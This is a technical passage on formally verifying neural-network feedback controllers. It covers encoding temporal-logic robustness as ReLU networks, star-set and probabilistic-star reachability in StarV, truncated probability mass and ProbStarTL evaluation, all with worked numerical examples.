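If a is the smaller number, the neuron in the first formula outputs zero and a remains. If b is smaller, the neuron outputs the difference, and subtracting it from a leaves b. The value a must also reach the output unchanged, so the network includes identity neurons, which copy a number from one layer to the next.

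Hashemi and colleagues use four ReLU neurons for the same purpose:

min(a, b) = ½ × (ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)).

The first two terms give a + b and the last two subtract |a − b|. For the maximum, the last two signs become plus. (In the paper's matrix formula for the maximum, two matrices appear in the wrong order.) The single-neuron and four-neuron versions give the same output, but the four-neuron version can create extra stars. Exact star analysis cuts a star wherever a neuron's input changes sign, which happens only where a = b for the single neuron, but also where a + b = 0 for the four neurons.

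For a longer window, the network compares the values in pairs, then compares the results in pairs, and so on. An "always" over 51 samples takes 50 comparisons in six layers. The depth of the formula network therefore grows logarithmically with the horizon and at most linearly with the number of operators in the formula.

Formulas with many alternatives become small networks. The persistence rule F(0..30) G(0..20) (29.5 ≤ speed ≤ 30.5) had about 10⁵⁰ alternatives in the direct check, but its network has 701 neurons in 11 layers. Of these neurons, 51 combine the two speed limits at each sample, 620 compute the minima over the 31 windows, and 30 compute the final maximum. When a verifier analyses the network exactly, the alternatives reappear as possible cuts, but it has to cut a star only where that star leaves a comparison undecided.

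### From the starting state to the robustness

The formula network takes a whole trajectory as input, but the verifier starts with only a set of initial states. Hashemi and colleagues therefore put a second network in front of the formula network, with one block for each time step. Each block uses a copy of the controller and a copy of the plant model to compute the next state, and passes on all earlier states through identity neurons. Because each block passes on one more state than the last, the network widens towards the end, and they call it a trapezium network.

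A small case shows the complete construction. Let the car with the one-neuron speed controller roll downhill, so that it gains 0.2 m/s per step when the brake is off. Its excess speed changes from e₀ to

e₁ = e₀ + 0.2 − 0.5 × ReLU(e₀).

The requirement is that the excess is at most 1.1 m/s at both steps, G(0..1) (e ≤ 1.1). Its robustness is the minimum of 1.1 − e₀ and 1.1 − e₁, and the difference between these two numbers is 0.2 − 0.5 × ReLU(e₀). The whole network is therefore

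y = ReLU(e₀), z = ReLU(0.2 − 0.5y), robustness = 1.1 − e₀ − z.

The first neuron is the controller and the second belongs to the formula. An identity neuron in each layer carries e₀ to the output. For e₀ = 0.2, the network computes y = 0.2, z = 0.1 and a robustness of 0.8. A direct calculation gives the same robustness, since the next excess is 0.3, which makes the two margins 0.9 and 0.8.

In realistic cases, the loop contributes far more neurons than the formula. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, so 50 control steps produce 250 layers with 5,000 ReLU neurons, even with a linear plant. The distance rule adds 50 neurons in six layers. The number of identity neurons grows with the square of the horizon, because every later block must copy every earlier state. With six state variables, the formula network receives 306 numbers after 50 steps. An engineer can reduce the amount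 of copying by passing on only the predicate values or, for a plain "always", only the lowest value so far.

### What the interval proves

In the downhill example, e₀ lies between −1 and 1. Exact star analysis splits this starting set at 0, where the brake engages, and at 0.4, where the step with the lower margin changes from step 1 to step 0.

| Starting excess e₀ | Robustness | Range |
|---|---|---|
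| −1 to 0 | 0.9 − e₀ | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5e₀ | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 1.1 − e₀ | 0.1 to 0.7 |

The robustness interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9. Its lower end is positive, so every trajectory satisfies the requirement, with a margin of 0.1 m/s in the worst case. If the upper end were negative, every trajectory would violate the requirement. If an exact interval has a negative lower end and a positive upper end, some trajectories violate the requirement and others satisfy it. The values of the predicate variables at the lower end then give a starting state that leads to the worst violation.

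The network also preserves the dependence between time steps. In the sign-flip example, where x₁ = −x₀, the formula F(0..1) (x ≥ −0.1) has a robustness of 0.1 + |x₀|. The robustness interval from 0.1 to 1.1 is entirely positive, which proves that the formula holds.

The interval is exact under the same conditions as the feasibility check, except that the plant model may also be a ReLU network. Hashemi and colleagues leave the motion between samples to a separate error analysis.

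With over-approximate stars, a negative lower end of the robustness interval may be spurious, and the neurons that encode the formula can cause this on their own. Suppose two safety margins a and b vary independently between 0.2 and 1.2, and both must be nonnegative. The lowest robustness is 0.2. But a − b ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle around the ReLU allows an output of 0.5 instead of 0 when a = b = 0.2, which gives a robustness of −0.3. Testing the two margins separately would have proved the requirement. For "a or b", the same triangle does not loosen the lower end, because its lower edges match the ReLU exactly.

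Controllers with smooth activation functions need another method, so Hashemi and colleagues compute a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast the robustness can change as the starting state changes. They then simulate a grid of starting states. If every starting state lies within a distance δ of a grid point, the robustness is always at least the lowest simulated value minus Lδ. In the downhill example, L is 1. A grid of 21 points from −1 to 1 gives δ = 0.05 and a lowest value of 0.1, so the true robustness is at least 0.05. A fine enough grid decides any case whose lowest robustness is not exactly zero. But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the same grid in six variables has about 86 million points.

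### When the plant is itself a trained network

Hashemi and colleagues allow the plant model to be a ReLU network trained on data, which is useful when nobody has reliable equations for the plant. The proof then covers the controller connected to this trained model. It covers the physical plant only if the verifier also accounts for the difference between the model and the plant. Deshmukh, one of the paper's co-authors, calls the neural plant model the "elephant in the room" in the slides *Logical Specifications meet Learning-based Control*.

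One remedy is to add the model's error at every step. If the model's prediction of each state variable is off by at most ε, the variable's next value is the prediction plus an unknown number between −ε and ε. Each unknown number becomes a new predicate variable in the star set, so 100 steps with two state variables add 200 predicate variables. The controller's later commands then respond to the disturbed states, as they would in reality.

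Alternatively, an engineer can compare the accumulated error with the robustness margin. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the closed loop multiplies any gap between two trajectories by at most 0.9 per step. The real state then stays within 0.1 of the predicted one, and a margin above 0.1 is large enough to allow for the error if the predicates change no faster than the state. If the factor is 1.1 instead, the bound after 50 steps is 11.6, which is too large to be useful for most requirements.

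Both calculations require a bound on the largest error anywhere in the region the system may visit. The average test-set error usually reported after training does not provide this bound.

### Experiments

Deshmukh lists results from the 2023 paper for loops in which the plant is a trained network. The layer sizes below run from input to output.

| Steps | Plant network | Controller network | Exact method | Approximate method |
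|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3, 10, 10, 10, 2 | 2, 50, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 | proved in 1,167 s | undecided after 35 s |
| 50 | 4, 10, 10, 3 | 3, 100, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 | proved in 1,903 s | undecided after 43 s |
| 53 | 2, 10, 10, 2 | 5, 20, 20, 20, 1 | proved in 260 s | proved in 24 s |
| 32 | 4, 8, 2 | 2, 8, 2 | proved in 78 s | not listed |

In three more runs over 35 steps, the exact method proved two requirements in 1,955 and 2,369 seconds and disproved a third in 1,023 seconds.

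The first loop contains about 8,700 ReLU neurons before the formula is added. The exact method finished it within 20 minutes, so most of those neurons must have needed no cut. The approximate method was 11 to 44 times as fast but settled only one of the three cases it was tried on. The horizon alone does not determine the time. The 50-step case, which has a wider controller and one more state variable, took longer than the 100-step one. Deshmukh thinks the method looks promising but does worse as trajectories get longer and the number of states grows.

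Training a controller to satisfy a formula is possible over much longer horizons. Deshmukh reports training a quadcopter to land on a moving platform, a 1,500-step task, in less than seven minutes. Training follows the gradient of the robustness, and the kinks in ReLU make this harder, so *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Feedback Controllers for Temporal Logic Tasks* (Fainekos, 2024) suggests smoother functions for the minima and maxima. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) generates code for a smooth version of STL from a formally verified definition. A controller trained this way still needs verification.

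### Using the interval to guide a search

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses the encoding to find violations faster. Its controllers are ordinary programs with "if" branches, and a trained network models the plant. A program with four branches can take about a million paths in ten steps, too many to search one by one.

RampoNN first computes the range of commands that each branch can produce. It then explores the tree of branch sequences and computes a robustness interval for each group of sequences with the same beginning. RampoNN discards a group if the lower end of its interval is positive, and extends the sequences by another step if the interval includes zero. Finally, the falsification tool S-TaLiRo searches for a real violation among the sequences that remain undecided. The intervals are wider than necessary because the range of commands for a branch doesn't record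 which state produced which command.

At every step, the tool adds a bound on the plant model's error, so a discarded group is also safe for the real plant if the bound is correct. Tsujio and colleagues assume this bound rather than derive it.

RampoNN also replaces the ReLU neurons with Bernstein polynomials. A Bernstein polynomial lies between its smallest and largest coefficients, so a program can bound it without any cuts. However, minima and maxima are no longer exact, because they are computed from |a − b|, which the polynomial only approximates. On the interval from −1 to 1, the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial for |x| is (1 + x²)/2. At x = 0 it equals 0.5 instead of 0, which makes the minimum too low by 0.25. Degree 4 reduces this error only to about 0.19. RampoNN widens the robustness interval by a bound on the error before it classifies a group.

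Tsujio and colleagues tested RampoNN on a water tank whose level must not rise above 8 and on a car engine that must keep either its speed below 100 mph or its revolutions below 4,300 per minute. With horizons of 2 to 10 steps and a three-hour time limit, RampoNN found the most violations and was the only tool to find the engine's violations at 10 steps. It cut the time to find violations by up to 98%. A version with ReLU networks left almost every group undecided and ran out of time.

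That comparison says little about exact star sets. The ReLU version used α-CROWN, a fast method that over-approximates, so its bounds were loose for a different reason than the ReLU encoding itself. An exact analysis would give tight bounds but might take too long. The advantage over α-CROWN is large all the same. For an engine model with five layers of 2,048 neurons, the computed set had about 18,700 times the volume found by sampling with ReLU and 20 times with Bernstein polynomials. (The paper's text puts the second figure at 19% above the sampled volume, but the volumes in its results table give the factor of 20.)

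In a debugging demonstration, RampoNN found a violation in a simple engine controller in 40 seconds. After a repair that added a safety mode, it found a new violation in the switch to that mode in about a minute. It found none in the third version in 17 minutes, but this doesn't prove that none exist, because S-TaLiRo had to search the undecided sequences and can miss violations.

### Choosing between the network and the direct check

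The network is useful when the engineer wants the margin, for instance to compare two controllers or to allow for a known model error. The direct check can also compute the lowest robustness, but it must solve a separate problem for each trace and alternative. The network also suits formulas with very many alternatives, such as the persistence rule.

Another reason to choose this method is that it can use existing software. Fainekos names CROWN, POLAR, Sherlock, Veritex and NNV as tools that can analyse the combined network. The user only has to build the network and run one of these tools to compute the range of its output.

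For a plain "always" formula or one with a few alternatives, the direct check is usually better. It adds no neurons, so an exact analysis needs no extra cuts and an approximate one needs no extra triangles. It can also reuse the same stored stars for many formulas, whereas a verifier that treats the combined network as a single object has to start again for each one.

Tran and colleagues say that an advantage of ProbStarTL is that it needs no large extra network. It evaluates formulas directly on the sets and returns a probability, which a robustness interval does not provide. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 1.6, the violations may come from half of the starting states or from a tiny part of them that the system almost never visits.

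## Describing random initial states and disturbances with probabilistic stars

To find out how often a violation occurs, the verifier needs to know how likely each starting state is. The tool StarV attaches this information to the star set itself and calls the result a probabilistic star, or ProbStar. Tran defines it as an ordinary star set, c + Vα with Cα ≤ d, whose predicate variables α follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The distribution gives the set a probability,

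P = Pr(Cα ≤ d), where α follows N(μ, Σ).

The probability of a probabilistic star is the chance that a draw from the full Gaussian satisfies the star's inequalities. It is usually below 1 even for the starting set, because the set's bounds exclude the Gaussian's tails.

In the car-following example, the starting set was gap = 56 + 2α₁ and speed = 30 + α₂, with both variables between −1 and 1. Suppose α₁ and α₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/3. The standard deviation is then 0.67 metres for the gap and 0.33 m/s for the speed. The limits of −1 and 1 are three standard deviations from the mean, so each variable stays within them with probability 0.9973. The probability that both do is 0.9973² = 0.9946, which is the probability of the starting ProbStar.

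If faster drivers tend to keep longer gaps, speed and gap are correlated. The engineer can put this correlation into Σ, or keep α as a list of independent standard normal variables and choose V so that VVᵀ = S, where S is the covariance matrix of the states.

### Affine maps and ReLU cuts

An affine map changes c and V but not the inequalities or the distribution of α, so the probability of the ProbStar stays the same. One second later, the gap in the example is 54 + 2α₁ − α₂. The gap now depends on the speed, and its standard deviation has grown to 0.75 metres. The new directions already include both changes, so the program does not have to calculate them separately.

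A ReLU cut makes two copies of the ProbStar and adds one inequality to each, such as α₁ ≥ 0 to one and α₁ ≤ 0 to the other. The copies share only the boundary, which has probability zero, so their probabilities add up to that of the original. The same is true after any number of cuts, which gives a simple test of an exact run. If the probabilities of the final stars do not add up to that of the starting set, the program has lost a star or its numerical integration is inaccurate.

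The one-neuron speed controller, which halves any positive excess speed at each step, shows how this works over time. Let the initial excess speed α be a standard normal variable truncated to [−2, 2]. The loop's two traces then have the following states and probabilities.

| Start | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 2 | α | 0.5α | 0.25α | 0.4772 |
| −2 ≤ α < 0 | α | α | α | 0.4772 |

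Each probability is Φ(2) − Φ(0), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The probabilities of the traces sum to 0.9545, and the remaining 0.0455 is the probability that the starting speed is outside the limits.

A set's probability does not depend on its size. After two steps, the braking cars occupy only the interval from 0 to 0.5, but they still have probability 0.4772. The slow cars' command is zero for every α, so the star of their commands is a single point, also with probability 0.4772. A ProbStar can represent this point because its probability comes from α, whereas a probability density would give the point a probability of zero.

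### Integrating a Gaussian over a polytope

The probability is a difference between two values of Φ for one variable, and a product of such differences for a box with independent variables. But ReLU cuts produce slanted polytopes, which generally have no such formula, so the program has to estimate the integral numerically.

The cars that break the distance rule after one second are a small example. They satisfy 2α₁ − 2.4α₂ ≤ −2 and fill a triangle in the starting box. With z₁ = 3α₁ and z₂ = 3α₂, both standard normal, the triangle is

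0 ≤ z₂ ≤ 3 and −3 ≤ z₁ ≤ −3 + 1.2z₂.

A program can draw z₂ at random from the part of the Gaussian between 0 and 3, then calculate the probability that z₁ lies within its limits. That probability is 0.035 when z₂ = 1 and 0.27 when z₂ = 2. The average of these probabilities over many draws, multiplied by the 0.4987 chance that z₂ lies between 0 and 3, approaches the probability of the triangle, which is 0.0255. With more variables, the program goes through them one at a time, and the limits for each depend on the values already drawn.

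Most draws are close to z₂ = 0 and contribute almost nothing, which makes the average noisy. *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (Botev, 2016) reduces the noise with minimax tilting, which shifts the sampling distributions towards the part of the region that contributes most and weights each draw to correct for the shift. The method chooses the shift that minimises the largest possible weight. Botev proved that the estimator's relative error vanishes in a limit of extreme cases, which are the hardest for ordinary sampling.

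Tran expresses the probability of a ProbStar as the probability that a normally distributed vector satisfies linear constraints. Botev's method estimates probabilities of this form, so StarV appears to use it. In one ten-dimensional example, the software for Botev's method estimated a probability of 1.163 in a million from 10,000 draws, with a relative error of 0.39%, and gave an upper bound of 1.729 in a million.

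The relative error measures how much the estimate would vary if the program repeated it with new draws. It does not prove that the true value lies in a certain range, even if the stars are exact. The upper bound is closer to a guarantee, but here it is 49% above the estimate, and there is no matching lower bound.

Integrating over a ProbStar is harder when it has more inequalities than variables, which is common because each cut adds an inequality. The entries of Cα are then linearly dependent, so their covariance matrix CΣCᵀ is singular, and an integrator written for full-rank matrices needs an extra preparation step. An engineer can test any integrator on a region whose probability is known. For example, if d standard normal variables all have pairwise correlation 0.5, the probability that all of them are positive is exactly 1/(d + 1).

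### Errors in published probabilities

Results for ACAS Xu, a family of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, show that such errors can be large. In *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, Goubault and Putot (2024) compared their method with ProbStar results from 2023. In one case, they proved that every input in the box meets the condition under test, so the correct ProbStar result is the probability of the box, 0.9866. The exact ProbStar analysis returned 0.9769, and a faster approximate mode returned a range of 0.9801 to 0.9804, which contains neither of these values.

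In the 2025 results of Tran and colleagues, the exact mode returned the correct value for this case, but the upper bound from the approximate mode was 0.9853, slightly below the true probability.

The relative error can be much larger for rare events. For another property, the exact analysis gave a published violation probability of 18.7 in a million in 2023 and 9.1 in a million in 2025. Goubault and Putot ran the 2023 analysis again and obtained 15.6 in a million on eight processor cores, 6.8 on four and 7.2 on one. Tran and colleagues also tested 10 million random inputs and found four violations, a rate of 0.4 in a million. If they sampled from the same distribution, a probability of 9.1 in a million should have produced about 91 violations.

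The number of stars may explain this gap. The estimate of 9.1 in a million is a sum over 80,621 stars, averaging about one in ten billion each. If the errors per star averaged that size and were all in the same direction, they would account for nearly the whole estimate. The sets themselves can still be exact, and a star that contains a violation still proves that the violation exists.

### Guaranteed bounds

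Goubault and Putot avoid this integration. They divide the range of each input into intervals whose probabilities they know, and pass one zonotope through the network for every combination of intervals. The lower bound on an event's probability is the total weight of the zonotopes that lie entirely inside the corresponding region. The upper bound also includes those that lie partly inside it.

For the speed controller, the probability that α lies between 1.2 and 2 is 0.0923. If the cuts are at whole numbers, the interval from 1 to 2 lies only partly in this range, so the bounds on this probability are 0 and 0.1359. An extra cut at 1.5 raises the lower bound to 0.0441.

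Bounds of this kind may be too wide for rare events. For the ACAS Xu property with only a few violations in a million, Goubault and Putot used 600,000 combinations of intervals and proved that the probability of a violation is between 0 and 0.02. Their method can handle a Gaussian whose mean or variance is known only to within an interval, which a single ProbStar cannot represent. The most precise version of their method requires independent inputs.

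Other researchers bound the probability by dividing the problem into parts until the lower and upper bounds are close enough. Boetius, Leue and Sutter, in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, repeatedly refine both bounds. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits the problem at neurons, much as a ReLU cut does, and bounds the probability of each part with linear approximations of the network. The paper proves the method sound and complete for ReLU networks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, search for regions that are certainly safe or certainly unsafe, and derive a guaranteed range from their probabilities.

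These methods analyse a network with random inputs, not a control loop. An engineer could first unroll the loop into one large network, as in the robustness calculation, but that network would grow with every time step.

### Probability outside the analysed set

The reachability analysis covers only the starting states in the box. The probability of starting outside the box, called the truncated mass, is 1 − 0.9946 = 0.0054 in the car-following example. The reported risk of breaking the distance rule depends on how the analyst treats this mass.

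| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| The car starts in the box and breaks the rule (joint) | 0.0255 |
| A car that starts in the box breaks the rule (conditional) | 0.0256 |
| A car breaks the rule, wherever it starts (bounds) | 0.0255 to 0.0309 |

If p is the joint probability and q is the probability of the box, the conditional probability is p/q. The lower bound for the whole Gaussian, p, assumes that no start outside the box leads to a violation, and the upper bound, p + 1 − q, assumes that every such start does. The bounds can be checked in this simple example. Under the full Gaussian, the margin after one second has a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 1.04 metres, so it is negative with probability 0.0274, which lies between the bounds.

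The conditional probability is correct if the limits are real, for instance because the system switches on only when the gap is within a certain range. If the engineer truncated the Gaussian only to make the analysis possible, a claim about the real system must use the bounds.

StarV returns joint probabilities. For ACAS Xu, Tran and colleagues list them next to the input probability, and add a minimum and a maximum for the whole input space. The networks have five inputs, and cutting each at three standard deviations gives an input probability of 0.9973⁵ = 0.9866 in most of their results. In the case with the rare violations, the minimum is 9.1 in a million and the maximum is 1.34%. Almost all of the maximum is probability removed by the cut, so a wider box could lower it but more accurate integration would hardly do so.

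These numbers do not measure the risk of a mid-air collision, because the input distribution comes from the choice of box rather than from flight data. Goubault and Putot point out that each input's mean is the middle of the box and its standard deviation is one third of the distance from the middle to the edge.

Truncating the random variables can lower the joint probability of satisfaction even when every trajectory satisfies the requirement. For adaptive cruise control, Tran and colleagues found a satisfaction probability of 0.9512 at horizons of 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps. The robustness intervals they list for comparison are all above 24, which means that every trajectory satisfies the requirement. Cutting four independent variables at 2.5 standard deviations also leaves a probability of exactly 0.9512. The missing 4.9% is therefore probably truncated mass rather than a failure rate, and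 the conditional probability of satisfaction is 1.

### Disturbances at every step

Wind, road slope and actuator errors affect the plant throughout the run. For a linear plant, they add a term to the update:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + Ewₖ.

Here wₖ is the random disturbance at step k, and E determines how it affects each state variable. Each wₖ adds a group of predicate variables with its own Gaussian and limits, and the columns of E become additional directions in the next star. Earlier stars get columns of zeros for the new variables, so a single list of variables still describes the whole trajectory. Disturbances at different steps can be independent, or Σ can link them to represent a gust that lasts several steps.

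Disturbances usually increase the number of traces. Suppose the speed controller example adds a disturbance of 0.1β to the next speed, where β is another standard normal variable truncated to [−2, 2]. A car that starts above the set speed now has an excess speed of 0.5α + 0.1β at step 1, which may be negative. The neuron therefore needs another cut, both for these cars and for those that start below the set speed.

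| Excess at step 0 | Excess at step 1 | Condition at step 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 0.5α + 0.1β ≥ 0 | 0.4283 |
| positive | negative | 0.5α + 0.1β < 0 | 0.0273 |
| negative | negative | α + 0.1β < 0 | 0.4418 |
| negative | positive | α + 0.1β ≥ 0 | 0.0137 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.9111, or 0.9545², because both variables must now stay within their limits. Without disturbances, two traces were enough for any number of steps.

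Truncating the distributions discards more probability with every new variable. A loop with four random initial variables and two disturbance variables per step has 104 variables after 50 steps. If they are independent and Gaussian, truncating each at three standard deviations keeps 0.9973¹⁰⁴ ≈ 75.5% of the probability and leaves 24.5% unanalysed. Wider truncation bounds quickly reduce the unanalysed share.

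| Cut, in standard deviations | Truncated mass, 5 variables | Truncated mass, 104 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 24.5% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.66% |
| 5 | 3 in a million | 60 in a million |
| 6 | 10 in a billion | 0.2 in a million |

The cut has to be at about 3.9 standard deviations to keep the truncated mass of 104 variables below 1%. If the variables are dependent, their individual probabilities can no longer be multiplied, but the truncated mass is at most the sum of the individual tails, which is 28.1% for the cut at three standard deviations.

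A wider cut makes the reachable sets larger, so more neurons need splitting. The engineer can limit this by choosing a different cut for each kind of variable. There are many disturbances, but they often have little effect on the state, so a wide cut for them may enlarge the sets only slightly. With the 100 disturbance variables cut at 5 standard deviations and the four initial-state variables at 3.5, the truncated probability mass is at most 0.19%.

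Tran and colleagues describe a StarV workflow that takes one random set, for the initial states, and they do not mention new disturbances at each step. For a linear plant, an engineer can include these disturbances by adding all their future values to the initial state as a queue. At each step, the plant uses the first entry and moves the others forward by one place, while the controller receives only the original measurements. The extended plant is still linear, so the same analysis applies, but two disturbance variables over 50 steps add 100 state variables. Sensor noise can enter through the same queue if the measurement includes the queue's first entry.

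### Plants and activation functions

StarV computes probabilities only for linear plants and for networks with piecewise-linear activation functions. Tran and colleagues list four such functions: ReLU, LeakyReLU, Satlin and Satlins. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does. Satlin leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and replaces anything outside that range with the nearer limit, and Satlins does the same for −1 and 1. Because these functions consist of straight pieces, a program can cut a ProbStar where the pieces meet and apply an affine map to each part. StarV also supports the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh, but only for analysis without probabilities.

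The tool accepts linear plants in continuous or discrete time. To check temporal formulas on neural control loops, it requires a discrete-time plant and a feedforward network as the controller. Tran and colleagues also analysed nine large linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions. They reduced the computation with a Krylov subspace method, which approximates the effect of a large matrix by working in a much smaller space.

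Ordinary star sets work with more kinds of plant than probabilistic stars do. VeriVITAL's NNV documentation page *Neural Network Control Systems* lists classes for linear and nonlinear plants in continuous and discrete time, and for hybrid systems. NNV encloses nonlinear motion in a larger set, which is enough to prove safety but not to determine a probability.

In the triangle around a ReLU, for example, giving the extra variable a separate Gaussian would describe a different system, because the neuron's actual output y depends entirely on its input. A program can still bound the probability of a violation without a distribution for y. The upper bound is the probability of all α for which at least one permitted y leads to a violation, and the lower bound is the probability of all α for which every permitted y does. These bounds treat α as random and y as merely unknown, a distinction that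 a ProbStar with one Gaussian over all its variables cannot express.

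## Computing the probability that a temporal formula holds

A ProbStar gives the probability of a set of states at one time step, but a temporal formula usually depends on several steps at once, and the separate probabilities for those steps do not determine the probability that the formula holds. In the one-neuron speed controller example, the initial excess speed α follows a standard normal distribution truncated to [−2, 2]. The excess is at least 1 m/s at step 0 with probability 0.1359, and at most 0.3 m/s at step 2 with probability 0.8622. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.117, but the correct probability that both conditions hold is 0.0436, because a car that starts with α ≥ 1 has an excess of 0.25α at step 2, so both hold only for α between 1 and 1.2.

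This calculation works because the states at both steps are functions of the same α. ProbStar Temporal Logic (ProbStarTL) extends the idea to whole formulas by translating each formula into conditions on the predicate variables and integrating the Gaussian over all values that meet them. Tran, Choi and colleagues introduced the logic in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Complex Behaviors of Learning-enabled Systems*, listed in the *Accepted papers* of HSCC 2025, a conference on hybrid systems.

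### Syntax and meaning

The predicates of ProbStarTL are linear inequalities p·x ≤ q. In his slides, Tran builds formulas from them with "not", "and", "next" ("next φ" is true if φ holds one step later) and "always" over a bounded interval. The other operators can be defined from these. For example, "eventually φ" means "not always not φ".

For one trace, the meaning of a formula φ at step t is the set S(φ, t) of all α for which φ holds at that step.

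| Formula | S(φ, t) |
|---|---|
| p·x ≤ q | all α of the trace with pVₜα ≤ q − pcₜ |
| ¬(p·x ≤ q) | all other α of the trace |
| φ ∧ ψ | the intersection of S(φ, t) and S(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the union of S(φ, t) and S(ψ, t) |
| next φ | S(φ, t + 1) |
| G(a..b) φ | the intersection of S(φ, s) for s from t + a to t + b |
| F(a..b) φ | the union of S(φ, s) for s from t + a to t + b |

Tran's slides describe the first set as the part of the reachable set that lies in the half-space. The two descriptions are equivalent as long as each part keeps its predicate variables. When "and" joins a condition at step 3 with one at step 8, the program has to combine their inequalities on α, not intersect the two regions in the state space.

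The slides also write the window of "always" as running from a to b, without adding the current step t. That can't be meant literally when one operator is inside another. The formula for long unsafe spells, F(0..T) (u ∧ G(0..5) u), would then depend only on steps 0 to 5, so its probability would be the same for every T. Tran's results change with T, so the program evidently adds the current step.

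Because the traces of an exact analysis overlap only on boundaries, the probability that the formula holds is the sum of the probabilities of S(φ, 0) over all traces. This probability does not depend on the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the formula, so a car that exceeds the required distance by a millimetre counts as much as one that exceeds it by 20 metres.

### Two normal forms

Tran and colleagues describe the evaluation in two stages. StarV first converts the formula into an abstract disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a group of predicates at particular time steps joined by "and". This form is abstract because it depends only on the formula. StarV then applies this form to the reachable sets to obtain a computable disjunctive normal form, in which every predicate is an inequality on α. Each alternative is then a ProbStar whose constraints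 include the inequalities of both the trace and the formula, so StarV can compute its probability. The feasibility check used the same expansion on the negated formula, but only tested whether any alternative had a solution.

Suppose the excess speed must fall to 0.25 m/s or less within two steps, F(0..2) (e ≤ 0.25). The abstract form has three alternatives:

e₀ ≤ 0.25, or e₁ ≤ 0.25, or e₂ ≤ 0.25.

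The speed controller has two traces. Cars that start too fast have an excess of α, 0.5α and 0.25α at the three steps, and slow cars keep their initial α. Substituting these states gives six ProbStars, listed here with their probabilities.

| Trace | e₀ ≤ 0.25 | e₁ ≤ 0.25 | e₂ ≤ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 2 | 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.25 (0.0987) | 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.5 (0.1915) | 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 (0.3413) |
| −2 ≤ α < 0 | whole trace (0.4772) | whole trace (0.4772) | whole trace (0.4772) |

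Together they cover all α from −2 to 1, so the formula holds with probability Φ(1) − Φ(−2) = 0.8186. The truncated mass is 0.0455, so the probability over the whole Gaussian is between 0.8186 and 0.8641. The true value is Φ(1) = 0.8413, because the cars that start below −2 satisfy the formula and those that start above 2 do not.

The negated formula holds for α between 1 and 2, which has probability 0.1359. Adding this to 0.8186 gives 0.9545, the probability of the starting set. An engineer can check any exact analysis this way by computing the two probabilities separately and comparing their sum with the probability of the starting set. The sum will be too small if the analysis lost a trace and too large if it counted an overlap twice.

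The same method can also compute the probability that the formula holds with a margin, meaning that its robustness is at least r. The engineer pushes all negations down to the predicates and then tightens every predicate by r. In the example, a margin of 0.1 m/s changes the limit from 0.25 to 0.15, and the formula then holds for α up to 0.6, with probability 0.7030. Repeating this for several values of r gives the distribution of the robustness. The robustness interval from the neurosymbolic method would run from −0.25 to 2.25 here, which shows that violations exist but does not give their probability of 0.1359.

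Negating e ≤ 0.25 gives e > 0.25, which a program usually replaces with e ≥ 0.25. This normally adds only a boundary of probability zero, but if a predicate does not depend on α, the boundary can be an entire trace. For example, the controller's command is exactly zero for all slow cars, so replacing "the command is negative" with "the command is at most zero" changes the predicate from false to true for all of them, an error of 0.4772 in the probability. A program can avoid this by evaluating constant predicates directly, with the strict inequality.

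### Rewriting "until"

StarV has no separate procedure for "until". Tran and colleagues replace it with an equivalent formula made of "always" and "eventually", which is possible because time is discrete and the intervals are bounded. Under the definition of "until" used so far, one such formula is

φ U(a..b) ψ = the disjunction, over s from a to b, of G(0..s−1) φ ∧ F(s..s) ψ.

Each alternative fixes the step s at which ψ becomes true and requires φ at all earlier steps. For s = 0 there are no earlier steps, and only ψ remains. The formula (m ≥ −1) U(2..4) (m ≥ 1), for a safety margin that must stay at or above −1 until it reaches 1, has three alternatives:

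- m₀ and m₁ are at least −1, and m₂ is at least 1
- m₀ to m₂ are at least −1, and m₃ is at least 1
- m₀ to m₃ are at least −1, and m₄ is at least 1

The formula φ U(a..b) ψ requires φ to hold only until ψ becomes true at some step from a to b. It is not equivalent to G(0..b) φ ∧ F(a..b) ψ, which requires φ to hold even after ψ has become true. For example, (speed > 0) U(0..5) (speed ≤ 0) describes a car that keeps rolling until it stops. The conjunction would instead require a positive speed at all six steps and a nonpositive speed at one of them, so its probability is zero for every controller. Requiring φ only before step a is too weak when a is smaller than b, because φ could then fail before ψ becomes true.

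### Overlapping alternatives

One trajectory can satisfy several alternatives, so the program cannot simply add their probabilities. In the speed example, the six probabilities add up to 2.06. Tran's slides use the inclusion-exclusion formula, which adds the probabilities of the single alternatives, subtracts those of all pairs, adds those of all triples, and so on. For the cars that start too fast, the calculation is

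(0.0987 + 0.1915 + 0.3413) − (0.0987 + 0.0987 + 0.1915) + 0.0987 = 0.3413.

Inclusion-exclusion over n alternatives takes 2ⁿ − 1 terms, each an integral over a polytope. Three alternatives need 7 terms, but the long-spell formula with T = 30 has 31 alternatives and needs more than 2.1 billion terms per trace. The terms can also be much larger than their alternating sum, so small relative errors in them may produce a large relative error in the result.

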